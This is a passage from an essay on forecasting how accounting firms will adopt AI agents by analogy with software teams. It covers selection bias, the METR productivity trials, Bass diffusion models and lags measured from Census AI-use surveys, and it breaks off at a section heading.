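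A forecaster makes the same mistake by sorting tasks by length, which is easy to measure, when delegation depends on whether a computer can check them. Suppose that people in both fields delegate 95% of the short tasks that a computer can check and 15% of those it can't. If 90% of short programming tasks are checkable, engineers delegate 87% of their short tasks. If 30% of short accounting tasks are checkable, accountants delegate 39%. The forecaster would have predicted 87% for accountants, although both groups treat the same kind of task identically.

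A practice can also change the mix of work. If agents make reconciliations so cheap that firms do them daily instead of monthly, the accounting shares might shift from 20/30/50 to 40/30/30, and the forecast would rise from 35% to 51%. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when a treatment affects the variable used for weighting, the weights have to describe the population after treatment. The partners therefore have to estimate what mix of work accountants will do once they have agents.

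Pearl and Bareinboim recommend drawing a diagram of the causes and marking each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both. If every mechanism might differ, the researcher can transfer nothing and has to study the target population from scratch. The partners could mark their five causes the same way. Their conclusions would still be weaker than those from a trial, since nobody assigned agents to engineers at random and early adopters are unusual.

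### Why not model the causes directly?

If so much depends on causes, the analogy may seem unnecessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, attacks arguments from resemblance in *Failure By Analogy* (2008). His first example is the hope that neural networks would be intelligent because, like the brain, they are massively parallel and distributed. He objects that a machine can share a feature with something that works and still not work. In a follow-up, *Failure By Affective Analogy*, he compares such reasoning to that of alchemists who tried to make gold by mixing lead with things that seemed similar to gold. On this view, the partners should stop thinking about software and work out what makes accountants delegate a task.

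The philosopher John Norton gives a related account of analogies that succeed. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, as happens when the sun strikes mountains on earth, and inferred that the moon has mountains. For Norton, the inference is justified because light and shadow work the same way in both places, and no general principle of analogy is needed. But this is little help in judging an analogy when the underlying fact is unclear, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, and it is usually unclear to forecasters.

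Yudkowsky's example also looks weaker now, because neural networks are the basis of the leading AI systems. This doesn't refute his argument, since resemblance to the brain was weak evidence and the networks needed much else before they worked. But it would have been a serious mistake to dismiss neural networks along with the analogy. One reader replied to the post that an analogy is useful as a "guess generator", so long as nobody assumes the guess is correct. Yudkowsky grants that a flying machine with flapping wings was worth trying once.

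A forecaster who models the causes directly still needs numbers, which the target field often can't supply. The partners might reason correctly that accountants will delegate more of the work that is easy to check, but they couldn't deduce that the rate will be 90% for one type of task and 40% for another. They can measure such rates in software. Lead users also show the combined effect of all the causes, including any the partners failed to list. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, and proposed an experiment to test the guess.

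Causal models are also unreliable when there is no case to check them against. A commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, a companion post by Yudkowsky, complained that you can make unobserved "deep causes" do "whatever you please". The partners could tell a persuasive causal story in which accountants delegate everything by 2029, and another in which they delegate nothing. Visiting a working team would rule out at least some of these stories.

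Yudkowsky's advice is right where the decisive cause is known and can be checked in the target field. If the law requires a human accountant to sign an audit, the partners should read the law, and spending time with engineers won't improve on that. For other cases, Farjoun (2008), in a response to Gavetti and colleagues, suggests that combining several methods may work better than analogy alone.

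Gavetti and colleagues' own simulation shows the risk of holding to an analogy too firmly. Their simulated firms entered an unfamiliar industry and had to make nine related choices. Some borrowed broad policies from an industry that looked similar, others started at random, and all then tried to improve one choice at a time. Firms that judged similarity by the features that mattered lost nothing by keeping the borrowed policies. Firms that chose a poor analogy and refused to depart from it typically did worse than firms that started at random and could change anything. The simulated firms could see at once whether a change would help, which real firms seldom can. The accounting partners would need to run their own trials to get that kind of feedback, and should be ready to revise the forecast when the results differ from what they saw in software.

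## Correcting for the unusual people who adopt first

Even if accounting is like software in every way that matters, the partners could still get the forecast wrong. The teams they visited chose to start early, and early adopters usually have more to gain than those who wait.

In a simplified example, software and accounting each have 100 firms. In both fields, the possible savings from agents are spread evenly between 0 and 20% of working hours. Switching uses the equivalent of 15% of every firm's hours, so only the 25 firms in each field that would save more than that switch, and they save 17.5% on average. A forecaster who visits the 25 software firms predicts that accounting firms will save 17.5% once they have all switched, but the average across all 100 would be 10%.

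The forecaster may also expect too many firms to switch, because the 17.5% saving is more than the 15% cost of switching. The other 75 firms would save only 7.5% on average, half that cost, so most of them will wait until the cost falls a lot or the agents improve.

Although the two fields in this example are identical and nobody exaggerates, the forecaster went wrong by treating the first adopters as typical of those who might adopt later. This error is known as selection bias.

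Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, describes a case from surgery. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. The operation did well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. Other researchers then found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

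Early adopters don't always have the most to gain. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, Tavneet Suri (2011) studied hybrid maize in Kenya, which many farmers did not plant even though it raised profits on average. Suri estimated that the farmers whose harvests would have increased the most were not planting it because poor infrastructure made the seed expensive to obtain. A second group planted it but gained less, and a third gained roughly nothing and moved in and out of using it.

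An accounting firm whose clients still send paper receipts could resemble Suri's first group. It might gain more from agents than any firm now using them, and might adopt them quickly once its clients send digital records. The partners should therefore ask non-adopters whether they expect little benefit or face a large obstacle to adopting, because the two answers lead to different forecasts.

### Opower's first ten sites

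Allcott measured how far early results can mislead. Electric utilities hired a company called Opower to mail households reports that compared their electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and suggested ways to save. Nearly all the utilities ran the program as a randomized trial. By February 2013, 58 utilities had run 111 trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the average result at the next 101.

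Households at the first ten sites cut their electricity use by about 1.7%, and those at the later sites by 1.26%. Allcott used two standard methods to adjust for differences between the households, such as electric heating and home size. The resulting predictions for the later sites were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or about a third and a half of the true saving. In a national program, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

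These adjustments work like reweighting software's rates of use by accounting's mix of tasks. Both methods can correct only for differences that the forecaster has measured, and one of these adjustments made the forecast worse. Homes with electric heating responded more strongly to the reports, and 36% of homes at the later sites had it, against 12% at the first ten. The adjustment therefore raised the prediction by about 0.24 points, but the later sites saved less. Allcott also predicted each later site's result separately and found no correlation between the predictions and the results.

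Allcott found three reasons for the decline:

- Utilities often began with heavy users of electricity, who had more to cut. When a utility extended the program to another group of households, the new group saved 0.09 points less on average than the one before.
- Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more.
- Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until others had shown that the program worked and conservation rules had become stricter. Their customers responded less, perhaps because they paid less attention to mail from the utility.

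Allcott had data from 111 trials, but the measured characteristics of the utilities together explained just under a third of the fall in savings between earlier and later sites.

Opower's founders started with personal connections, approached between 50 and 100 utilities, and went ahead with those that agreed. They did not set out to pick the most responsive utilities. If the accounting partners visit whichever software teams agree to see them, they are choosing in much the same way.

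The bias could be larger for AI agents than it was for Opower. Opower sent nearly the same report everywhere, and only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year. Software teams decide for themselves whether and how to use agents, so early adopters can differ more from later ones. But selection can also work in the opposite direction. Allcott points out that an innovative organisation may already have several similar programs, so a new one adds less there than it would elsewhere.

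### Customers whose purchases predict failure

Early enthusiasm can even be a sign that a product will not spread. In *Harbingers of Failure*, Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2015) analyzed purchases at a large American convenience store chain, where 40% of 8,809 new products lasted three years. They first sorted customers by the share of their new-product purchases that had failed. Then they checked who bought a later set of products in the first 15 weeks.

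A product was more likely to last if customers with a good record bought it, and less likely if those with a bad record did. The researchers call the second group "harbingers" of failure. At average total sales, a product's chance of lasting was about 31% lower when harbingers accounted for 50% of sales rather than 25%. Their repeat purchases were a stronger sign of failure. When the researchers defined harbingers by products that they had bought at least three times, the reduction was 56%.

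The researchers also tested their predictions on 1,213 products they had set aside. Predicting that every product would fail would have been right 54.1% of the time. Using total early sales raised accuracy to only 55.0%, while using sales to each group of customers raised it to 61.4%, or about 78 more correct predictions than with total sales. A retailer could not have used this exact model at the time, because the researchers fitted it to three-year outcomes that were still unknown when the later products went on sale.

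The likely explanation is that harbingers have unusual tastes, since they also bought more of the established products that few other people wanted. *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure* (Simester, Tucker and Yang, 2019) extended the finding to whole zip codes. Households in "harbinger zip codes" also bought unpopular products at a second retailer, donated to congressional candidates who were less likely to win, and saw their house prices rise more slowly than those in neighboring zip codes. Evidence from people who moved suggests that this happens more because similar people choose to live in the same places than because neighbors influence one another.

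Shampoo and snacks differ greatly from work tools, where a measurable saving may matter more than taste. Still, a harbinger and a lead user can look the same to a visitor, since both start early, buy again and speak warmly of the product. To help tell them apart, the partners can ask what else a software team adopted early in the past ten years and how much of it other teams later took up. If most of it died out, the team's enthusiasm for agents is weak evidence of what others will do.

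But the partners should keep such a team in their notes. Anderson and colleagues found that their model became less accurate when they left out the harbingers' purchases. A practice that appeals only to teams with a poor record is less likely to spread than one that also appeals to teams with a good record.

### The first states to pass a law

Political scientists have proposed that a US state policy is more likely to become national if it starts in a state that is rich, urban or known for innovation. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, tested such ideas on 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which became national through Congress, the courts or the president. Their statistical model predicted which policies would become national, using 40 yes-or-no facts about each policy and the states where it began.

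The model was right 57.3% of the time, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data into training and test sets. Connor and Clauset report that the middle 90% of their trials ranged from 52.9% to 61.7%. Predicting that no policy would become national would have been right 52% of the time, so the model looks slightly but reliably better than this simple guess.

That range understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only different ways of dividing the same 170 policies. A rough standard error for accuracy on 170 cases is √(0.573 × 0.427 / 170), or 3.8 percentage points. The model's advantage is 5 points, or about eight policies, so it could easily be chance. The policies are also not independent. Nine of the 14 health policies that began after 1980 became national, but five did so through the Affordable Care Act and four through an earlier health law, HIPAA. When the researchers kept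 only the five most informative facts, accuracy fell to 51.8%.

States with a reputation for innovation, such as California and Massachusetts, started about as many policies that stalled as policies that became national. Connor and Clauset suggest that earlier researchers saw a pattern because they concentrated on the successes. A forecaster who remembers only the practices that spread from software to other fields will make the same mistake.

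The growing number of states with a law was more informative about timing. The researchers fitted a growth curve using only the dates on which the first five states allowed same-sex marriage. The curve put 2015, when the Supreme Court extended same-sex marriage to the whole country, among the three most likely years, and gave a 39% chance to the five years centered on it. The equivalent figure for laws restricting the ingredients of methamphetamine was also 39%, but it fell to 26% when the researchers used ten states instead of five, because the curve then missed a rush of 15 states in late 2005.

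This is thin support for predicting dates, because it comes from two policies that the researchers already knew had become national. The method also assumes that a policy will become national eventually, so a forecaster would need to add a separate probability that it never does. In 2018 the method gave 2023 as the median date for national legalization of recreational marijuana, which had not happened by the end of that year. One such miss is weak evidence against the method, because half of all outcomes should come later than the median.

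### What early users believe about their own work

The partners will get much of their information by asking engineers how much agents help, and engineers can be badly wrong about this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

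Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts had also expected a reduction, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers used the AI tools available from February to June 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what the researchers measured is still a warning for forecasters. The researchers calculated the slowdown from times the developers had recorded, so the developers' overall impression contradicted their own records.

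METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. These are the estimates from both trials:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include no change. METR considers the new data unreliable because the keenest users were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some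 people off.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. Selection made Opower's early results too high to predict results at later sites, but it probably made METR's results too low for the developers it wanted to study. Forecasters need to find out who is missing from the data because that determines whether to adjust an estimate up or down.

The developers did seem to have some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second trial and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The partners could reasonably use engineers' opinions to choose which tasks to investigate, then measure the size of the benefit another way.

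METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time for a project that hardly needs one.

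Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

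### Applying the corrections

The partners' best protection against mistaken beliefs is to measure outcomes. They could ask each software team for the hours spent per finished job before and after it adopted agents, and for the number of faults that customers found later. The amount of code written is a poor substitute. At the AI company Anthropic, the average contributor's code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, and Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much more research this represented. (Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.)

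In the simplest version of the model that METR (2026) published, the gain depends on how much of a researcher's time went on coding before AI:

**Gain in research output = (gain in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)**

If coding took up half of researchers' time, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If it took up a quarter, the figure is about 1.7. The gain is smaller than eightfold because the model assumes AI has not sped up the rest of the job, and extra code is worth less when the other work does not keep pace. Similarly, an accounting firm that drafted eight times as many reports could not complete eight times as much client work if partners still had to discuss each report with a client.

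The partners should also look for people who tried agents and stopped, since they won't meet them by visiting teams that still use agents. Suppose ten teams adopted agents. Six kept them and save 20% of their hours, while four lost 5% and gave up. The average result of trying agents is then (6 × 20% − 4 × 5%) / 10, or 10%, half of what the partners would record by visiting only the six teams that kept them. To find the teams that stopped, the partners can ask each engineer in their chain of referrals which teams have abandoned agents, and why.

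Later adopters in the lead field are often a better guide than the first ones. The partners earlier combined engineers' rates of use with accounting's mix of tasks and got 35%. If the engineers were among the keenest in their field, that figure applies to equally keen accountants. Suppose software teams that started a year later delegate 70% rather than 90% of the tasks a computer can check, 25% rather than 40% of those a person can check quickly, and 5% rather than 10% of the rest. The forecast for accounting then falls to (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.25) + (0.5 × 0.05), or 24%.

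It is best to compare pioneers and later teams in the same calendar month. Agents improve quickly, so teams that start later may save more in their first month than the pioneers did in theirs, even if they have less to gain from any given tool. Comparing first months could therefore hide the difference between the teams.

Surveys of the wider workforce give a further check. According to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of US workers said in March 2026 that they had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work. Among those who had used it in the past week, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week. These workers may misjudge their savings as much as developers do, and hours saved per week are not comparable with speed on particular tasks. But a forecaster who heard only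 from METR's respondents, who reported a median speedup of three times, would probably have expected much larger savings.

Finally, the partners can shrink the estimate towards what they would have predicted without visiting anyone:

**Corrected estimate = w × result among early adopters + (1 − w) × prior estimate**

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1, and it should be lower when the early adopters are few, self-selected or known only from their own reports. Savings at Opower's later sites were about three-quarters of those at its first ten, so a forecaster with a prior estimate of zero should have used a weight of about 0.75. Since software teams select themselves more than Opower's households did, the partners might choose 0.5. If early teams save 20% of their hours and the prior estimate from earlier office technologies is 4%, the corrected estimate is 12%.

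If the partners have already included later adopters and teams that gave up, the weight should be closer to 1, because otherwise they will correct for the same bias twice. If high costs are keeping out the firms with the most to gain, as in Suri's study, shrinking the estimate could make it less accurate.

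## Estimating how many years the target field is behind

After these corrections, the partners may have a fair idea of how much accountants will use agents, but they still need to estimate when. The simplest way is the constant-lag method. The forecaster finds a level of use that both fields have already reached, counts the years between the dates they reached it, and assumes that the target field will stay that many years behind the lead field.

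### Airliners and combat aircraft

The standard example of precursor forecasting uses this method to predict the speed of transport aircraft from that of combat aircraft. Forecasters associate it with Ralph Lenz, a US Air Force planner who wrote the MIT master's thesis *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (1959). The usual chart plots the speeds of both kinds of aircraft from the 1920s onward on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth makes a straight line. Transports reach each speed some years after combat aircraft do. One mark shows Mach 2.7 (2.7 times the speed of sound), the planned speed of Boeing's supersonic airliner.

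Hetman considers finding the lag the main difficulty, because devices in the two fields rarely perform at exactly the same level and the forecaster has to interpolate. Individual aircraft give a rough idea of it:

| Speed | Combat aircraft, year in service | Airliner, year in service | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 mph | Curtiss P-6E, 1932 | Douglas DC-3, 1936 | 4 years |
| About 600 mph | Republic F-84, 1947 | Boeing 707, 1958 | 11 years |
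| Mach 2 | Lockheed F-104, 1958 | Concorde, 1976 | 18 years |

These are top speeds for the fighters and cruising speeds for the airliners, and choosing different aircraft would change each lag by a year or two. Even so, the lag clearly grew. A forecaster in 1960 who assumed a constant 11 years would have expected passengers to fly at Mach 2 in 1969. Concorde's prototype first flew that year, but Concorde didn't enter passenger service until 1976.

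The larger error was about what airlines would buy. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Only two airlines bought Concorde, and after it retired in 2003 the fastest airliners were again about as fast as the 707. A forecaster who had noticed the growing lag and correctly predicted supersonic passenger service in 1976 would still have been wrong about nearly all passengers, who kept flying below the speed of sound.

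The National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971) identified the problem at the time. (Lenz worked with its committee as an outside representative.) The report points out that if speed were the right trend, the new "air buses" should all have been Mach 2 aircraft. But the airlines cared mainly about the cost of carrying a ton for a mile. The new aircraft did fit the trend in ton-miles per hour, which an airliner can raise by carrying more as well as by flying faster.

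Air forces paid for speed because it helped them win fights, but airlines had no such reason. Checking for a rational connection between the two fields, or a common cause, as Hetman requires, would have exposed this difference. The accounting partners could make the same mistake if they track how long agents run unattended. Software teams may value long runs because they can test the result at the end, while accountants may prefer short jobs that they can check one at a time.

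### How the date depends on the lag

Suppose 10% of firms in the lead field used agents in 2022 and 20% did in 2024, and the target field reached 10% in 2025. The lag at 10% is three years, so if the lag stays constant, the target field will reach 20% in 2027.

| Lag at the 20% level | Target reaches 20% in | Target's time from 10% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2026 | 1 year |
| 3 years | 2027 | 2 years |
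| 5 years | 2029 | 4 years |

A constant lag means that the target field advances at the same rate as the lead field did. If the partners have reason to think accountants will move more slowly, for example because of hourly billing or the need for a signature, they should expect the lag to grow.

The starting lag is uncertain too. If each field was surveyed once a year, the lead field could have passed 10% at any time in the year before its 2022 survey, and the target field at any time in the year before its 2025 survey. The true lag could be anywhere from two to four years.

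Another limit is that the lead field's history can guide the target only up to the level the lead field has reached today. Beyond that, the partners would have to forecast software as well. According to *Net Technical Assessment* (Hawxhurst, 1974), a study for the Pentagon of how to compare American and Soviet technology, when the Soviet Union was behind, its progress was predictable for a period equal to the lag divided by its relative effort. If accounting is three years behind and moving one and a half times as fast as software did, software's history can guide the forecast for only two years.

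Hawxhurst also reproduces a chart in which the American lead in comparable weapons shrinks from the mid-1950s to the mid-1960s, so lags can shrink too. He warns that old intelligence makes the current lag less certain. Year-old survey results have the same effect in a field that changes every few months.

### The Bass model

The constant-lag method copies the lead field's curve and moves it to the right. An alternative is to describe the curve with a few numbers and ask which of them the target shares. The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed the best-known way to do this in 1969. In his model, some people adopt a product independently of others, and some adopt because others already have. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. Then:

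**Adoption rate among those left = p + qF**

Here p is the coefficient of innovation, the rate at which people adopt without any influence from earlier adopters. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much the rate rises as others adopt. To get new adopters as a share of all eventual adopters, multiply by the share who are left:

**dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)**

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, adoption starts at 3% a year. When half of the eventual adopters have adopted, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year. That is 11% of the whole group, because only half are left. Growth then slows as the model runs out of people, which produces the S shape. Starting from zero, the share at time t is:

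**F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))**

A new product has no sales history from which to estimate p and q, so forecasters borrow them from an earlier product that they judge to be similar. Changing only q has these effects:

| Years since launch | q = 0.38 | q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 7% |
| 5 | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 81% | 62% |

After two years the curves are too close to distinguish with an ordinary survey, but after ten they differ by almost 20 percentage points. Early data from the target field are therefore little help in checking whether the borrowed q was right.

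In the model, a constant lag is justified if the two fields have the same p, q and ceiling. If they start three years apart, the lag is then three years at every level. But if the lead field has q = 0.38 and the target, starting three years later, has q = 0.25, the lag grows from 3.3 years when each field reaches 10% to 4.8 years at 50% and 6.2 years at 80%. A forecaster who measured the lag at 10% and held it constant would predict the target's halfway point a year and a half too early.

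The forecaster needs a third number, the ceiling, because F is a share of those who will ever adopt. If 60% of accounting firms will ever use agents for reconciliations, 33% of eventual adopters is only 20% of all firms. The model also assumes that no adopter stops using the technology, so F can never fall.

*A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) collected 213 sets of estimates from 15 articles. The averages were 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, so forecasters with no better analogy often start from those values. The estimates varied with the kind of product and the statistical method. They also came mostly from products that had sold well enough to leave a sales history to analyze, so they mainly describe how successful products spread.

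Borrowed values have performed poorly in tests. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The Use of Analogies in Forecasting the Annual Sales of New Electronics Products*, used earlier products to predict the sales of later ones and found large errors. Annual sales are hard to forecast because they depend on how steep the adoption curve is that year. The total share of adopters by 2029 is easier to forecast, since high sales in one year can offset low sales in another. But the choice of analogy matters for both, and products that look alike can spread at very different rates.

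### Lags in farming and between countries

The best early study of lags is Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957), which fitted S-shaped curves to the share of corn land that farmers in different American states planted with hybrid seed. In Iowa the share rose from about 10% to 90% in roughly four years in the late 1930s. In Alabama it began rising about a decade later, rose more slowly and leveled off at a lower share.

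Griliches found that the date farmers began adopting hybrid corn and the speed at which adoption spread had different causes. No single hybrid suited every climate, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and seed companies began where they expected the best market. This largely determined when farmers could start. How quickly they then switched depended mainly on how much more they would earn. A lag measured at the start therefore reflected the suppliers' decisions more than the farmers', and gave little information about how quickly Alabama's farmers would switch.

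The reasons non-adopters give for waiting therefore also help predict how the lag will change. If accountants are waiting for agents that work with their ledgers, the lag could shrink soon after a good product appears, but it will probably grow if they expect to gain less from agents.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with wide variation between technologies and between countries. They adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. The 45 years are counted from invention, so the lag between two countries was usually shorter. If lags have been shrinking for two centuries, one estimated from an older technology, such as electricity or the telephone, will probably be too long for AI. Lags between countries may also be too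 long for firms, because a country has far more to change than an accounting firm that can buy a subscription in an afternoon.

### AI use in the information sector and in all firms

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey lets forecasters measure lags in AI use. It goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The obvious lead field is the information sector, which includes software publishers as well as newspapers, film studios and telecom companies.

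The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reports that 13.8% of businesses in the information sector used AI in autumn 2023, compared with 3.8% of all businesses. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the figure for all businesses had reached about 10% by late 2025. In the two weeks to November 16, 2025, it was 17.3%. On these numbers, the share of all businesses using AI passed 13.8% in autumn 2025, two years after the information sector was at that level.

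But the two-year lag comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about AI in any business function, which also covers uses such as drafting advertisements or organizing tax records. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) compared answers to both versions and found that the gap varies by industry, so a forecaster can't join the two series by multiplying the older one by a single factor.

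Measured by the older question alone, the information sector passed 10% some time before autumn 2023 and businesses as a whole reached it in late 2025, so the lag at 10% was at least two years. Businesses as a whole had not reached 13.8% when the question changed. They had been gaining about three percentage points a year, and at that pace they would have reached 13.8% in early 2027, a lag of almost three and a half years.

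On the newer question, 39.7% of information businesses and 19.8% of all businesses used AI in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts all businesses at 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, and at 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1, the latest wave in its table. The wording changed again on October 19, when the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The first result with the new term was 24.2%, so the change does not seem to have made much difference.

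All businesses are thus still well below the level of the information sector in spring 2026, and the forecaster has to extrapolate. The date depends heavily on which months set the pace:

| Period used for the pace | Points gained per year | All businesses reach 39.7% | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to early May 2026 | 4.8 | Late 2029 | 3.6 years |
| November 2025 to early October 2026 | 8.3 | August 2028 | 2.3 years |
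| Early May to early October 2026 | 12.1 | January 2028 | 1.7 years |

These estimates probably understate the lags somewhat. The Bureau found no significant change in the information sector between December 2025 and May 2026, so the sector may have reached its spring level months earlier.

A lag of two to three and a half years reasonably summarizes the answers to both versions of the question, but it is only a lag in using AI at all. A business counts as a user whether one employee asked a chatbot a question or agents did half the work. Accounting firms will probably reorganize jobs some years after they first use the tools, as happened with the personal computer.

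### Lags where both groups have reached the same level

Other comparisons need less extrapolation. According to Willison's calculation, which averages six surveys at a time, about 30% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI by February 2026, and 40.7% did by October. Among businesses with 100 to 249 employees, 33.5% used AI in October. If adoption among the larger businesses rose steadily, it passed 33.5% in April, so the smaller businesses were about half a year behind.

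Statistics Canada figures allow a similar calculation. In the second quarter of 2024, 6.7% of urban businesses and 3.3% of rural businesses had used AI in the past 12 months. Two years later the shares were 21.0% and 9.9%. The urban share would have reached 9.9% in late 2024 if it grew by a constant number of percentage points, or in early 2025 if it grew at a constant percentage rate. This puts rural businesses 1.3 to 1.6 years behind.

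Both groups roughly tripled their use in those two years, which widened the gap between them from 3.4 to 11.1 percentage points without putting rural businesses more years behind. When two groups grow at the same percentage rate and one is at half the other's level, the lag stays constant at the time it takes use to double, about 1.3 years here. Growth at this rate cannot continue for long, since neither group can exceed 100%.

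Small lags are hard to measure. In Kent Applied's table, 24.7% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in late June 2026, and 22.0% did two weeks later. Few businesses can have stopped using AI in two weeks, so most of the drop is probably sampling noise. At a growth rate of 8.3 percentage points a year, an error of 2.7 points shifts the estimated lag by almost four months. The sector's lead over all businesses, averaged over 12 weeks, fell from 2.9 to 1.8 points in less than a year. At the same growth rate, that is a fall from about four months to about two and a half.

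A forecaster can also mistake noise for a ceiling. In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart of the Census data in which AI use at the largest companies had fallen from about 14% to 12%. A forecaster who took this for the top of the S-curve would have expected little further growth. AI use at those companies rose by about ten percentage points between February and October 2026, although this rise was measured with the broader question.

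Businesses' own expectations may be more useful over a few months. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% expected to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that use at the end of June was in line with this. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports that businesses surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected use to reach 22% within six months. Actual use was between 20% and 22% from May to July. The partners could ask other accounting firms the same question about agents, though two good six-month forecasts are no evidence about plans for 2029.

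The level also depends on which businesses are measured and how they are counted. The working paper puts use at 18% of businesses, or 32% when businesses are weighted by number of employees. Among very large businesses in information, professional services and finance, the unweighted rate was already 50% to 60%. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, when the Census figure was about 24%. A forecaster who took the lead field's level from one of these measures and the target field's from another could greatly overestimate or underestimate the lag.

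### Why a stable order does not fix the lag

The order in which sectors take up AI has changed little. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) compares AI use across 19 American sectors in 2017 and 2025–26. In 2017, the share of businesses using AI ranged from 1.5% in agriculture to 7.1% in information. The correlation between those shares and the sectors' AI use in 2025–26 was 0.89, even though generative AI arrived in between. This is good evidence that the information sector's lead was not a temporary accident.

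The correlation does not determine the lag, because it is the same whether every sector gains the same amount or all of them grow in proportion. Suppose three sectors start at 2%, 4% and 6%. They could later be at 12%, 24% and 36%, or at 30%, 32% and 34%. The correlation with the starting shares is 1 in both cases, but the lowest sector is at a third of the leader's level in the first case and has almost caught up in the second.

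The order of sectors was less stable when Gan used the share of employees who worked at AI-using businesses in 2017, instead of the share of businesses. The correlation with later use fell to 0.32, because a few large companies in retail, transportation and manufacturing dominated the employee measure. The share of businesses using AI in 2017 also correlated closely with use of cloud computing (0.92) and specialized software (0.90), so the order may reflect how readily sectors buy digital tools in general.

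Broad sectors also combine industries that the partners need to compare. Official statistics put accounting firms in professional services, together with companies that write custom software for clients. Gan's finer data cover 198 industries and use the share of jobs held by AI specialists in 2016 as the early measure, but within sectors that share had a correlation of only 0.21 with later AI use. The partners can therefore infer little about how far accounting is behind software from the fact that professional services are ahead of most of the economy.

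The partners would do better to collect dates from both fields on a measure that fits the forecast, such as when a tenth, and later a fifth, of teams let agents prepare work that people only review. Two levels are enough to show whether the lag is growing. If accounting has reached only the first, the partners should use a range of lags for the second. If software teams reached a level in mid-2026 and the lag is two to three and a half years, accounting teams would reach it between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. The later date only just falls within the period covered by the firm's hiring plan.

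## Combining several analogies into a probability

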